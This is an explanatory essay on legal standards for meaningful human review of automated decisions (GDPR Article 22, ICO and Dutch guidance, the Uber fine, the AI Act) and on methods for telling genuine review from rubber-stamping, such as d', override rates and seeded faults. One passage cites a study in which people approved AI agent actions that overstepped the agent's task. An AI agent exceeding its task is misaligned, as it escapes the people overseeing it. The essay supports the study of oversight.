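Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if a person is really involved. This gives organisations an incentive to add someone who just clicks "approve". European data protection authorities state, in guidelines quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than a token gesture. The Dutch regulator also concedes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful.

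In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case arose after a lender refused a woman a loan because SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about her. When she asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

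The Court was worried about a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score that the agency had calculated, and the agency wouldn't have had to explain a decision that was officially the lender's. The same gap could arise when a security company sells fraud scores to banks. If a bank's staff nearly always freeze the accounts that the company scores above 80, the company may be making automated decisions about people it has never dealt with.

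The judgment doesn't set a rate at which reviewers must depart from a score. The legal question is how heavily the decision relies on the score. Agreement alone can't show this, since careful reviewers also agree with a good score most of the time, so an organisation needs evidence of how its reviewers check scores.

Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerns what people can ask to know about automated decisions that affect them. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every calculation step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation,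 which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

The word "actually" means that a written rationale has to be faithful as well as clear. Someone in the organisation therefore has to know whether the explanations are faithful, even if the employee who sends them out doesn't. The Dutch regulator has also drafted guidelines on the right to an explanation. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, by the lawyers Bodewits, Flamant and Baltus, advises companies to test whether their explanations are concrete and personal, and to avoid speculative wording.

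### The British criteria

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22 as Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles replaced a general ban on significant automated decisions with a more permissive system based on safeguards. The ban still partly applies to sensitive data, such as health records.

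The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and the ICO's draft lists five criteria for what is meaningful. The human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks";
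- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The fourth is the closest any of these regulators comes to saying what a reviewer must understand, but the ICO doesn't define "logic". A workable reading is that the reviewer knows what the score stands for, which facts went into it, roughly how they affect it, and when it tends to be wrong. For the invented account score, the reviewer would need to know, among other things, that the lock depends on the combination of a new country and unusual downloads. "Logic" can hardly mean tracing every calculation, because then nobody would be qualified to review a large scoring model.

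The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Organisations "must" ensure that human involvement is active, not just a token gesture, but the five criteria come under "should". A company could in principle argue that its reviewer was meaningfully involved without understanding the logic, but that would be hard to win if the reviewer had only the score to go on.

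The criteria apply to each decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are a common way of coping with volume, but they are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. If software locks 500 accounts a day and an analyst inspects 20 of them, the other 480 lockouts are solely automated decisions, however good the analyst is. Spot checks are still useful for monitoring the system.

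In the ICO's example of acceptable practice, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning. The manager does not have to collect all the evidence again. The practice is acceptable because the manager reviews the data before the employee gets the warning and could decide against it.

This guidance is still a draft. The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). In July, the ICO's list of planned guidance gave "Winter 2026" for the final version, and in November the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described it as forthcoming. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions will follow. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code will probably not take effect before 2027. Courts will then have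 to take it into account in relevant cases, which gives it more force than ordinary guidance.

### What the Dutch regulator adds

The Dutch regulator published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. It covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, it requires reviewers to have adequate AI literacy. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the guidance as examples and questions for organisations to work through, so it is less of a test than the British list.

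The March consultation draft gives examples of what a human reviewer can notice that an algorithm misses. In one, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. In another, a misplaced comma turns an ordinary payment into an enormous one that looks like fraud. A model may also treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person's address is confidential for their own protection. If reviewers aren't free to consider such facts, their assessment may mean so little that the decision still counts as solely automated.

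So a reviewer could understand how the model works and still not be meaningfully involved, because the software shows only the information the model has already used. The reviewer who phoned the employee in Lisbon would do well under the Dutch approach, even if they understood the scoring formula poorly. The British criteria also require reviewers to consider the relevant data, but put more weight on understanding the system. Reviewers probably need both local facts and an understanding of the system, since they have to know whether the score already includes those facts.

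The draft also warns that reviewers have biases and that gathering more personal information can itself harm the person being assessed. It describes an insurance intermediary that tells its reviewers not to decide in customers' favour too often. That instruction could make their involvement meaningless even if they are well trained and have formal authority. It lists workload, the order in which data appears and screen design as further topics, which makes these legal questions as well as management ones. A reviewer with 20 seconds per case, for example, may have formal authority to disagree with a score but too little time to judge whether they should.

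The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, also published a report on human oversight in September 2025. The report challenges the assumption that adding a person to an automated process is enough to make it safe, and stresses the conditions that person works under. It isn't binding on companies, and neither it nor the Dutch guidance sets a minimum level of understanding that a reviewer could be tested against.

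### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, the largest penalty so far under Article 22. The case began with a complaint from more than 170 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The regulator also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about this.

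Uber disputes much of the Dutch regulator's decision. It told Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. Uber also says, in the Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), that it abandoned the policies years ago and that its current process includes human review. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by October.

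The fine gives little guidance on how much a reviewer must understand, because the case involved no reviewers. The finding rested on the "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that passed on the complaint. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came closer to the question in 2023, when it found that the human part in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers for alleged fraud had been little more than symbolic, and treated those decisions as automated. No court has ruled on much of the range between a symbolic reviewer and one who understands the system well.

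The fine shows that even a temporary suspension can be significant. A SOC that plans to freeze accounts first and investigate later shouldn't assume that a quick review afterwards keeps it outside Article 22.

### The AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR covers the decision, while the EU's AI Act regulates the system that helps make it. The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists many of these by their use. Under the Act, a provider develops a system and a deployer uses it. Four of the Act's articles are relevant to the reviewer.

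| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that let the deployer interpret the output, covering accuracy, limitations and known risks |
| 14 | Provider, with measures the deployer may have to carry out | Make it possible for a person to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice failures, override an output and stop the system |
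| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role in a significant decision and the decision's main elements |

Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for a tendency towards over-reliance. The experiments on explanations suggest that awareness won't help much without an easy way to check the answer. The whole list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so overseeing a simple system requires less than overseeing a complicated one.

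Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the affected person can ask for an explanation when the deployer made the decision "on the basis of" the system's output, even if the decision wasn't based solely on that output. A company can therefore take a decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR by involving a capable human and still owe the person an explanation under the AI Act. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides this right.

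These duties do not apply to most security tools. One entry in Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity networks, but the Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. The language model that drafts the office rule is therefore unlikely to be high-risk under that entry. Another entry covers credit scoring but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's fraud score is unlikely to be high-risk under it.

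Each exception is narrower than it looks. The one for fraud applies only to the credit-scoring entry, so it doesn't exempt a system that another entry covers. Annex III also lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, or that inform decisions to dismiss them. A score that ranks employees by how likely they are to steal data could well fall under that entry, even if the vendor sells it as a security product. The Act lets providers argue that a listed system poses no significant risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, as this kind of score does.

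These exceptions also don't change what the GDPR requires. A bank that lets a fraud model freeze accounts without human involvement can break Article 22 even if the AI Act doesn't treat the model as high-risk.

The AI Act's duties for Annex III systems, including those in Articles 13, 14 and 26, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also delayed, so it probably has little effect before then either. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018 and remains the more pressing concern.

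### California and American banks

California regulations that took effect in January 2026 define human involvement. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing or jobs, have until January 2027 to comply with the rules for that use. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a human who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

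California's standard is lower than the British draft's. A Californian reviewer has to know what a score of 82 means and how to use it, but the definition doesn't mention the system's logic. California's criteria are binding, though, while the British ones are recommendations in a draft. A company operating in both places would be sensible to train its reviewers to the British standard, since it covers nearly everything California requires.

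All these tests concern a decision about one person. For someone approving the scoring model itself, the 2011 guidance for American banks from two regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is more useful. It introduced "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the guidance, these people also need an incentive to find faults, which they lack if their bonus depends on the model's launch, and enough standing for others to act on what they find.

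The regulators replaced that document in April 2026 with more flexible, nonbinding guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents. The new guidance therefore doesn't cover how a bank should review a language model that writes fraud rules, though "effective challenge" still describes the reviewer's job well.

### One approval and many later decisions

Suppose a bank asks an AI for a rule to detect stolen accounts. The AI proposes freezing any account that sends more than 1,000 euros to a new payee within an hour of logging in from a new country. A reviewer reads the rule, tests it on old records, phones the fraud team and approves it. Three days later, the rule freezes the account of a customer who has just moved abroad and is paying the deposit on a flat. This raises the question of whether a human decided to freeze her account.

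A reviewer who understands a rule and approves it has arguably decided what will happen to everyone who meets its conditions, and the software only carries out that decision. The ICO accepts this reasoning for some rules, such as when a business decides in advance which payment cards it takes and its software rejects the others. It shouldn't matter that an AI drafted the rule, because managers often sign rules that junior colleagues have written, and those are still the managers' rules. But the argument depends on the reviewer having understood the rule, so it hardly applies to someone who clicked "approve" because the AI proposed it.

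But in the same draft, the ICO says that a human who merely designs or builds a system isn't meaningfully involved in its decisions. Design happens long before the system deals with any real person, so the designer can't alter a particular outcome. A human must be involved before the decision affects the person, while someone can still change it. Here, the reviewer knew nothing about this customer on Monday, and no human was looking by Thursday, when the facts were available.

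The two remarks conflict only if the freezing rule is like the card rule, but the two rules differ. A shop that doesn't take a certain card can't be wrong about a customer who presents one, because having that card is the whole reason for the refusal. The bank treats travelling and paying a deposit as evidence that a thief is using the account, so it can be wrong about the customer. The freezing rule is therefore much closer to the ICO's example of a lettings platform, which judges people by their payment history and behaviour and counts as making decisions of its own.

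The line won't always be this clear. A bank could describe its rule as a policy against large payments to new payees from new countries, which would make those conditions the whole reason for the freeze. Its argument would be stronger if it applied the policy to everyone and told customers in advance. But if staff lift the freeze whenever a customer proves who she is, the rule's purpose was to check identity.

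The Uber case supports the same conclusion under EU law. People at Uber presumably chose the rating below which drivers lost their accounts, but the Dutch regulator still treated the deactivations as automated decisions. Article 22 has no exception for simple rules, and the Dutch draft counts decision trees and formulas as algorithms, as well as machine learning. The appeal could change this, but for now a European bank would be unwise to rely on Monday's approval.

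Someone who approves a scoring model and a threshold of 80 usually can't tell which combinations of facts will produce a score of 81. Unlike the reviewer of a written rule, who at least knows whom it will affect, they haven't chosen the outcome for those cases even in general terms.

The best reading is that approving a rule once is a human decision about the rule, not about the people it later affects. A reviewer who fully understands the rule can make it fairer, but that understanding does not count as human involvement when the rule is later applied to someone.

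A bank in this position can have the rule alert an analyst, who looks at the case and decides whether to freeze the account. The analyst needs to meet the criteria for involvement every time. Staffing this at night is expensive, and the review may be too slow to stop a thief. The bank can instead choose a milder automatic response, such as holding the one payment until the customer confirms it through her app. A short hold is less likely to have a significant effect on her, though it could if the delay makes her lose the flat.

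Otherwise the bank can accept that the freeze is an automated decision and meet the conditions for making one. In the EU, the decision must fall under one of the three exceptions. In the UK, the bank usually only has to provide the safeguards described in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). Under these, it must tell the customer about the decision and let her respond to it, contest it and have a human look at it again.

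The ICO calls this later review "human intervention", to distinguish it from involvement in the original decision. The reviewer should see the facts the system used and anything the customer adds, and be able to reverse the freeze. They should also be trained to understand the system's outputs, limitations and risks. That list leaves out the system's "logic". This may be an oversight, because the bank must also explain to the customer how and why it reached the decision. To support that explanation, the draft recommends an audit trail of the main decision points. For the freezing rule, that could be the two matching records and the version of the rule in force on Thursday.

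AI agents will make it harder to judge whether human review is meaningful. An agent might notice a new kind of fraud, draft a rule, adjust a threshold and freeze the matching accounts, with a person approving only one step along the way. The ICO asked for evidence on such systems in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports the ICO's current view that organisations must assess the whole workflow, and that human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions isn't necessarily meaningful. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) notes that this includes decisions that mix automated and human steps. To be meaningful, the person's approval would have to come while it can still change what happens to the customer.

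Speed matters as much as the quality of the review. British law gives a bank up to a month to respond to a customer's challenge, and longer if the case is complex, but the customer may have to pay a landlord's deposit within days.

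## How to tell genuine review from unexplained acceptance

A bank that relies on analysts to review account freezes may one day have to show a court that they really do so. Its approval log would show what the analysts did, but to judge whether their review was genuine, the court would also need to know what they would have done with a faulty case. If a log lists 500 approved rules and all of them were sound, the reviewers may have read each rule carefully or approved them all without reading any.

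### Two reviewers who both approve 95%

In an invented example, an AI submits 1,000 detection rules, 50 of them faulty. One reviewer checks them all and rejects 50, of which 40 are faulty and 10 are sound. Another rejects 50 at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules approved | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |
| Faulty rules caught | 40 of 50 (80%) | 2.5 of 50 (5%) |
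| Sound rules rejected | 10 of 950 (1%) | 47.5 of 950 (5%) |
| Faulty rules that go live | 10 | 47.5 |
| $d'$ | 3.15 | 0 |

The approval rate doesn't distinguish genuine review from unexplained acceptance. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, make the same point about AI systems generally: if people approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be strong or the review may be a formality. They call it "fictional human oversight" when reviewers cannot, in practice, judge the outputs independently.

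The last row comes from signal detection theory, which deals with how well people and instruments tell a signal from noise. It assumes that every rule strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious, and that these impressions follow two bell curves of the same width, with a higher average for faulty rules than for sound ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is $d'$ ("d-prime"):

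$$d' = z(\text{share of faulty rules rejected}) - z(\text{share of sound rules rejected})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the careful reviewer, $z(0.80)$ is 0.84 and $z(0.0105)$ is −2.31, so $d'$ is 3.15. The random reviewer rejects 5% of both kinds, so $d'$ is 0.

$d'$ is useful because it separates skill from strictness. A stricter reviewer with the same $d'$ might catch 95% of the faulty rules but would also reject about 63 sound ones. Which reviewer an organisation should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as with the threshold for a risk score.

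It is hard to tell whether reviewers catch faulty rules without knowing which rules are faulty. Rejected rules never run, so nobody learns whether they would have worked, and an approved rule that misses attacks may leave no record of them. Running some rejected rules in alert-only mode would provide part of the missing information. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record what kind of human review each sampled output received, along with any defects found later, their severity and how long they took to find. A SOC could keep the same record for its rules, although it would learn about a bad reviewer only after the faulty rules had gone live.

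### What override rates have shown in practice

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score a woman's risk of further violence after she reports a violent partner. Officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the system's score in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*. An outside audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure and concludes that officers are in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm. The audit had limited data, as The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes. In 2024, officials still put the rate at about 95%, but it isn't clear how many separate measurements these reports are based on.

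The figure alone doesn't support the audit's conclusion, since the careful reviewer of the 1,000 rules also accepts 95%. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that of 98 women whose killings a judicial review examined, 55 had scores of negligible or low risk. That is a strong reason to examine the scores, but it doesn't show whether the officers failed to check them or checked and found nothing to contradict them.

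Polish job centres had an even lower override rate. Until 2019 they used a computer-scored interview to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help each person could get. Clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 results. If they were reviewing the results carefully, the interview must have almost never put anyone in the wrong group, which is hard to believe of a short questionnaire.

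*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, includes a comparison of the override rate with the machine's error rate among its indicators. It says that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is right over enough cases. If 5% of rules are faulty, there is a 60% chance that a batch of 10 contains no faulty rule, so approving all 10 is little evidence of a failure to review. For a batch of 60 the chance is only about 5%, and a reviewer who has rejected none of them should be able to explain why. But an override rate that matches the error rate doesn't prove that the review is genuine, because a reviewer who rejects rules at random can have the same rate.

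A study of American bail judges provides the best evidence that the number of overrides is a poor measure of their quality. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large city where an algorithm predicts whether a defendant, if released before trial, will miss court or be arrested for a new crime. Judges see its recommendation and often override it. Because some judges release more people than others, the researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate.

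They also faced the problem that rejected rules pose, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The city assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants. The researchers could therefore estimate the missing outcomes from defendants whom other judges had released.

When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have. Nearly 70% did no better than someone overriding at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, but they overrode it about as often as the rest, at similar risk scores and for similar defendants.

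The good judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a violent offence while on release. In a SOC, the reviewer who phones the employee in Lisbon resembles the good judges, while an analyst who locks every foreign login for a week after a break-in elsewhere might resemble the weaker ones.

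People can also follow an algorithm for reasons that have little to do with whether they believe it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then went back to normal. Defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment to compare cases in which judges did and didn't receive recommendations, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation protects the judge from blame if the decision turns out badly. A reviewer who approves an AI's rule has the same protection, and may approve the rule without having any opinion of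 it.

### When the scores were wrong by accident

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to a test with known errors. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also labelled cases "mandatory" if they had the highest predicted risk that a child would be removed from home, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate these. The tool miscalculated some of its inputs, so some of the scores they saw were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared workers' decisions on cases with correct and incorrect scores.

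The workers caught many of the errors. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations into the under-scored cases led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% for the others, so the extra investigations were mostly useful.

They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overriding the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues also measured errors against the score the tool should have displayed, which was only a prediction.

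This evidence comes from trained workers making serious decisions on the job, and it shows that people can genuinely review scores. But the conditions were unusually good because the workers had heard the call, could look at the underlying records, and had learned to decide without a score. They received no explanations of the scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues aren't sure whether explanations would have exposed the glitch or discouraged people from opening the records.

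The workers also seem to have corrected individual cases for months without discovering that the tool was broken. Reviewers can therefore genuinely review each score and still fail to notice that the scoring model needs repair. If someone had collected the overrides and looked for a pattern, they might have found the fault sooner.

### Time, clicks and written reasons

Time spent is easy to measure, and a very short time can rule out genuine review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, taking 1.2 seconds per claim on average. Cigna disputed the report, but if the figure is right, the doctors can't have been reading patients' files. If a replay report takes 40 seconds to load, someone who approves the rule after 10 seconds hasn't seen the report.

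A long review time proves much less than a short one, because the reviewer may have left the page open while doing something else. Still, cutting the time available makes review worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. Newly promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and fewer of those patents are valid. So an organisation can set a minimum review time, below which an approval doesn't count, but it shouldn't rank reviewers by how long they take.

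Opening the explanation may even be a bad sign. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI also used its explanations more in their final decisions, while people who used the underlying evidence relied on the AI less. The correlation for explanations was small (0.26) and doesn't show which caused which. Still, if the software can log only one thing, it should log whether the reviewer opened the matching records rather than the explanation. Counting changed decisions, as the dashboard study did, is no better unless someone also records whether each change improved the decision.

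Academic peer review shows that a reviewer can submit written reasons without checking the work. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, with no human contribution. Each of those reviews would have satisfied a form that asks for written reasons. Naito also cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two other large conferences contained at least two references that were probably invented. The reviewers let these papers through, though anyone who looked up the references could have caught the problem.

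Written reasons are more useful if someone audits them. A colleague could pick ten approvals a month, look up the log records they cite and ask the finance department whether the phone call happened. An audit like this doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer misses, but it makes it risky to claim a check that was never done.

### Comparing decisions with an earlier judgement

If reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, the organisation can see what the AI's answer did to it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two measures for this. Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and is the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and is the share in which the person kept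 the right answer:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong at first, AI right, switched}}{\text{wrong at first, AI right}} \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right at first, AI wrong, kept}}{\text{right at first, AI wrong}}$$

The first judgement is necessary because agreement with a correct AI may mean only that the person already had the same answer.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were fake. After judging each review, they saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was wrong half the time. For some participants, the software also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI.

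| | AI's answer only | Answer and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before the AI's answer | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after it | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues read the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But without highlighting, people kept their first answer almost as often when it was wrong (70%) as when it was right (72%), which suggests they were mostly just stubborn. With highlighting, they kept about 61% of wrong answers and 69% of right ones, which does suggest some ability to tell good advice from bad. Both measures are needed to tell whether people are judging the advice or just keeping their first answer.

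Both measures leave out the most dangerous cases for a SOC, those where the person and the AI make the same mistake. If a reviewer spots only 5 of the 50 faulty rules before reading the AI's rationales and still rejects those 5 afterward, relative self-reliance is 100%, even though the other 45 faulty rules go live.

There is also no accepted standard to compare a reviewer's results with. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and finds no agreement on which measure to use. Twenty of the studies tested novices.

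### How much of the decision is the reviewer's

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of the outcome comes from the person and how much from the machine. Their formula uses entropy, written $H$, which is the average uncertainty about a result. In the simple case where the machine makes a recommendation $Y$ and the person makes the final decision $Z$, the human contribution is

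$$\frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}.$$

The numerator is the uncertainty about the person's decision that remains once the recommendation is known. The measure is 0 if the person always follows the recommendation, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the recommendation gives no clue to the decision.

Suppose a model recommends locking 500 of 1,000 accounts and leaving the other 500 open, and it is wrong about 10% of each group. Four reviewers would score as follows:

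- One who follows every recommendation scores 0.
- One who reverses exactly the 100 wrong recommendations scores 0.47.
- One who reverses 10% of each group at random also scores 0.47.
- One who ignores the model and tosses a coin for each account scores 1.

Random rejection thus raises the measure as much as perfect judgement does, and tossing a coin raises it most. Douer and Meyer's model rules out such behaviour by assuming a rational person who combines the recommendation with separate information, but a real organisation can't assume its reviewers do this. Their measure is useful for showing how much difference a reviewer makes, but it doesn't show whether that difference is an improvement.

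A value near 0 is worth investigating, although an excellent model would produce one even with an excellent reviewer. The reviewer's own impression may match the value. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes experiments in which people felt more responsible for results when the set-up gave them more influence over those results, so a reviewer who says their approval makes no difference may well be right.

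### Predicting what a rule will match

A more direct test is to show the reviewer some log records and ask which ones the rule will match, before anyone runs it. For the office rule with its finance exclusion, the records might include:

- Word starting PowerShell, which matches;
- Excel starting a program called `mycmd.exe`, which doesn't;
- Word starting a copy of the shell that an attacker has renamed, which doesn't;
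- Excel starting a shell with "quarterly" in the command line, which doesn't, because of the exclusion.

One way to check whether reviewers understand a rule is to have them predict which of ten records it will match. If half of the records match, someone who guesses will get nine or more right only about 1% of the time, so even a test this short can help distinguish understanding from guessing. Someone who approved the rule only because the AI proposed it would probably fail. The test takes a few minutes, the software can mark it, and reviewers can use a wrong answer to find the condition they misread.

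The same test works for a score if the software can recalculate it. For the locked account in the invented formula, the question might be whether it would stay locked if the login had come from a familiar country. A reviewer who had seen only the Shapley bars would probably say yes, which is wrong.

A reviewer can pass this test and still approve a bad rule. Anyone who reads Snort rules could predict what the rule on port 22 would match without knowing that it was the wrong port. Reviewers also need to be tested on whether they check the rule against real conditions, because prediction only tests whether they understand it.

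### Planting known faults

A seeded fault is a known error that a tester places in the review queue to check whether review is genuine. The tester takes a sound rule and changes one thing, such as turning an `and` into an `or`, widening an exclusion or naming a field that the logs don't contain, then submits it looking like any other draft. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tests of this kind for people who approve the actions of AI agents. It says the false proposals should be harmless and the system should block them before they take effect. For a detection rule, that means the software must refuse to deploy the seeded rule even if the reviewer approves it.

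The test needs three further precautions. Rules with seeded faults should be mixed with sound ones, because otherwise a reviewer could catch every fault by rejecting everything. Some faults should be in drafts that the AI presents with high confidence, or the reviewer could do well just by rejecting whatever the AI seems unsure about. Before the test, someone should also confirm that a competent person could find each fault with the tools and time available, because missing a fault that nobody could have found is evidence about the procedure, not the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly treats effective oversight as depending on whether errors are detectable and whether the overseer can find them and act on them.

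Laboratory results suggest that organisations should expect reviewers to accept many wrong outputs. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who were asked to allow or refuse an AI agent's actions allowed between 40% and 67% of those that overstepped the agent's task, depending on the permission system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice in only 40% of trials without explanations and 38% with them. Professionals reviewing familiar material may well do better, but an organisation shouldn't assume so without testing them.

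*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on drafts that contained either no error or one planted wrong figure. When it could look up only one figure, it caught 32% of the errors, while looking up a line at random would have caught 15%. With nine lookups it caught them all. The study didn't test people, but comparing human reviewers with random checking would also be useful, because it separates knowing where to look from looking a lot. The task was easier than reviewing rules in one respect, because every error was on a list of lines that the reviewer could work through, whereas no list would lead a rule reviewer to the quarterly accounts script.

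Even a perfect score on a small test also leaves a reviewer's true miss rate uncertain. Suppose a reviewer catches all 20 seeded faults. If their true miss rate is $m$, the chance of that result is $(1-m)^{20}$, which falls to 5% when $m$ is about 14%. So at 95% confidence, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. To get that limit below 5%, the reviewer would have to catch 59 faults in a row, which would take more than a year at one a week. A team can reach that number sooner by pooling its reviewers' results, but a good average could then hide one person who catches nothing.

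Pooling different kinds of fault has the same drawback. The careful reviewer who caught 80% of the faults could have caught every wrong field name and none of the loose exclusions. When testing time is limited, it makes sense to seed mostly the faults that do the most damage and that the automated tests can't catch.

Seeding also gives reviewers something to find, which may keep them attentive. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which experts stopped watching closely because the automation was reliably right, and became vigilant again when its reliability varied. So the catch rate may apply only while the testing continues, which is a reason to keep testing at a low rate and to tell reviewers that it happens but not when.

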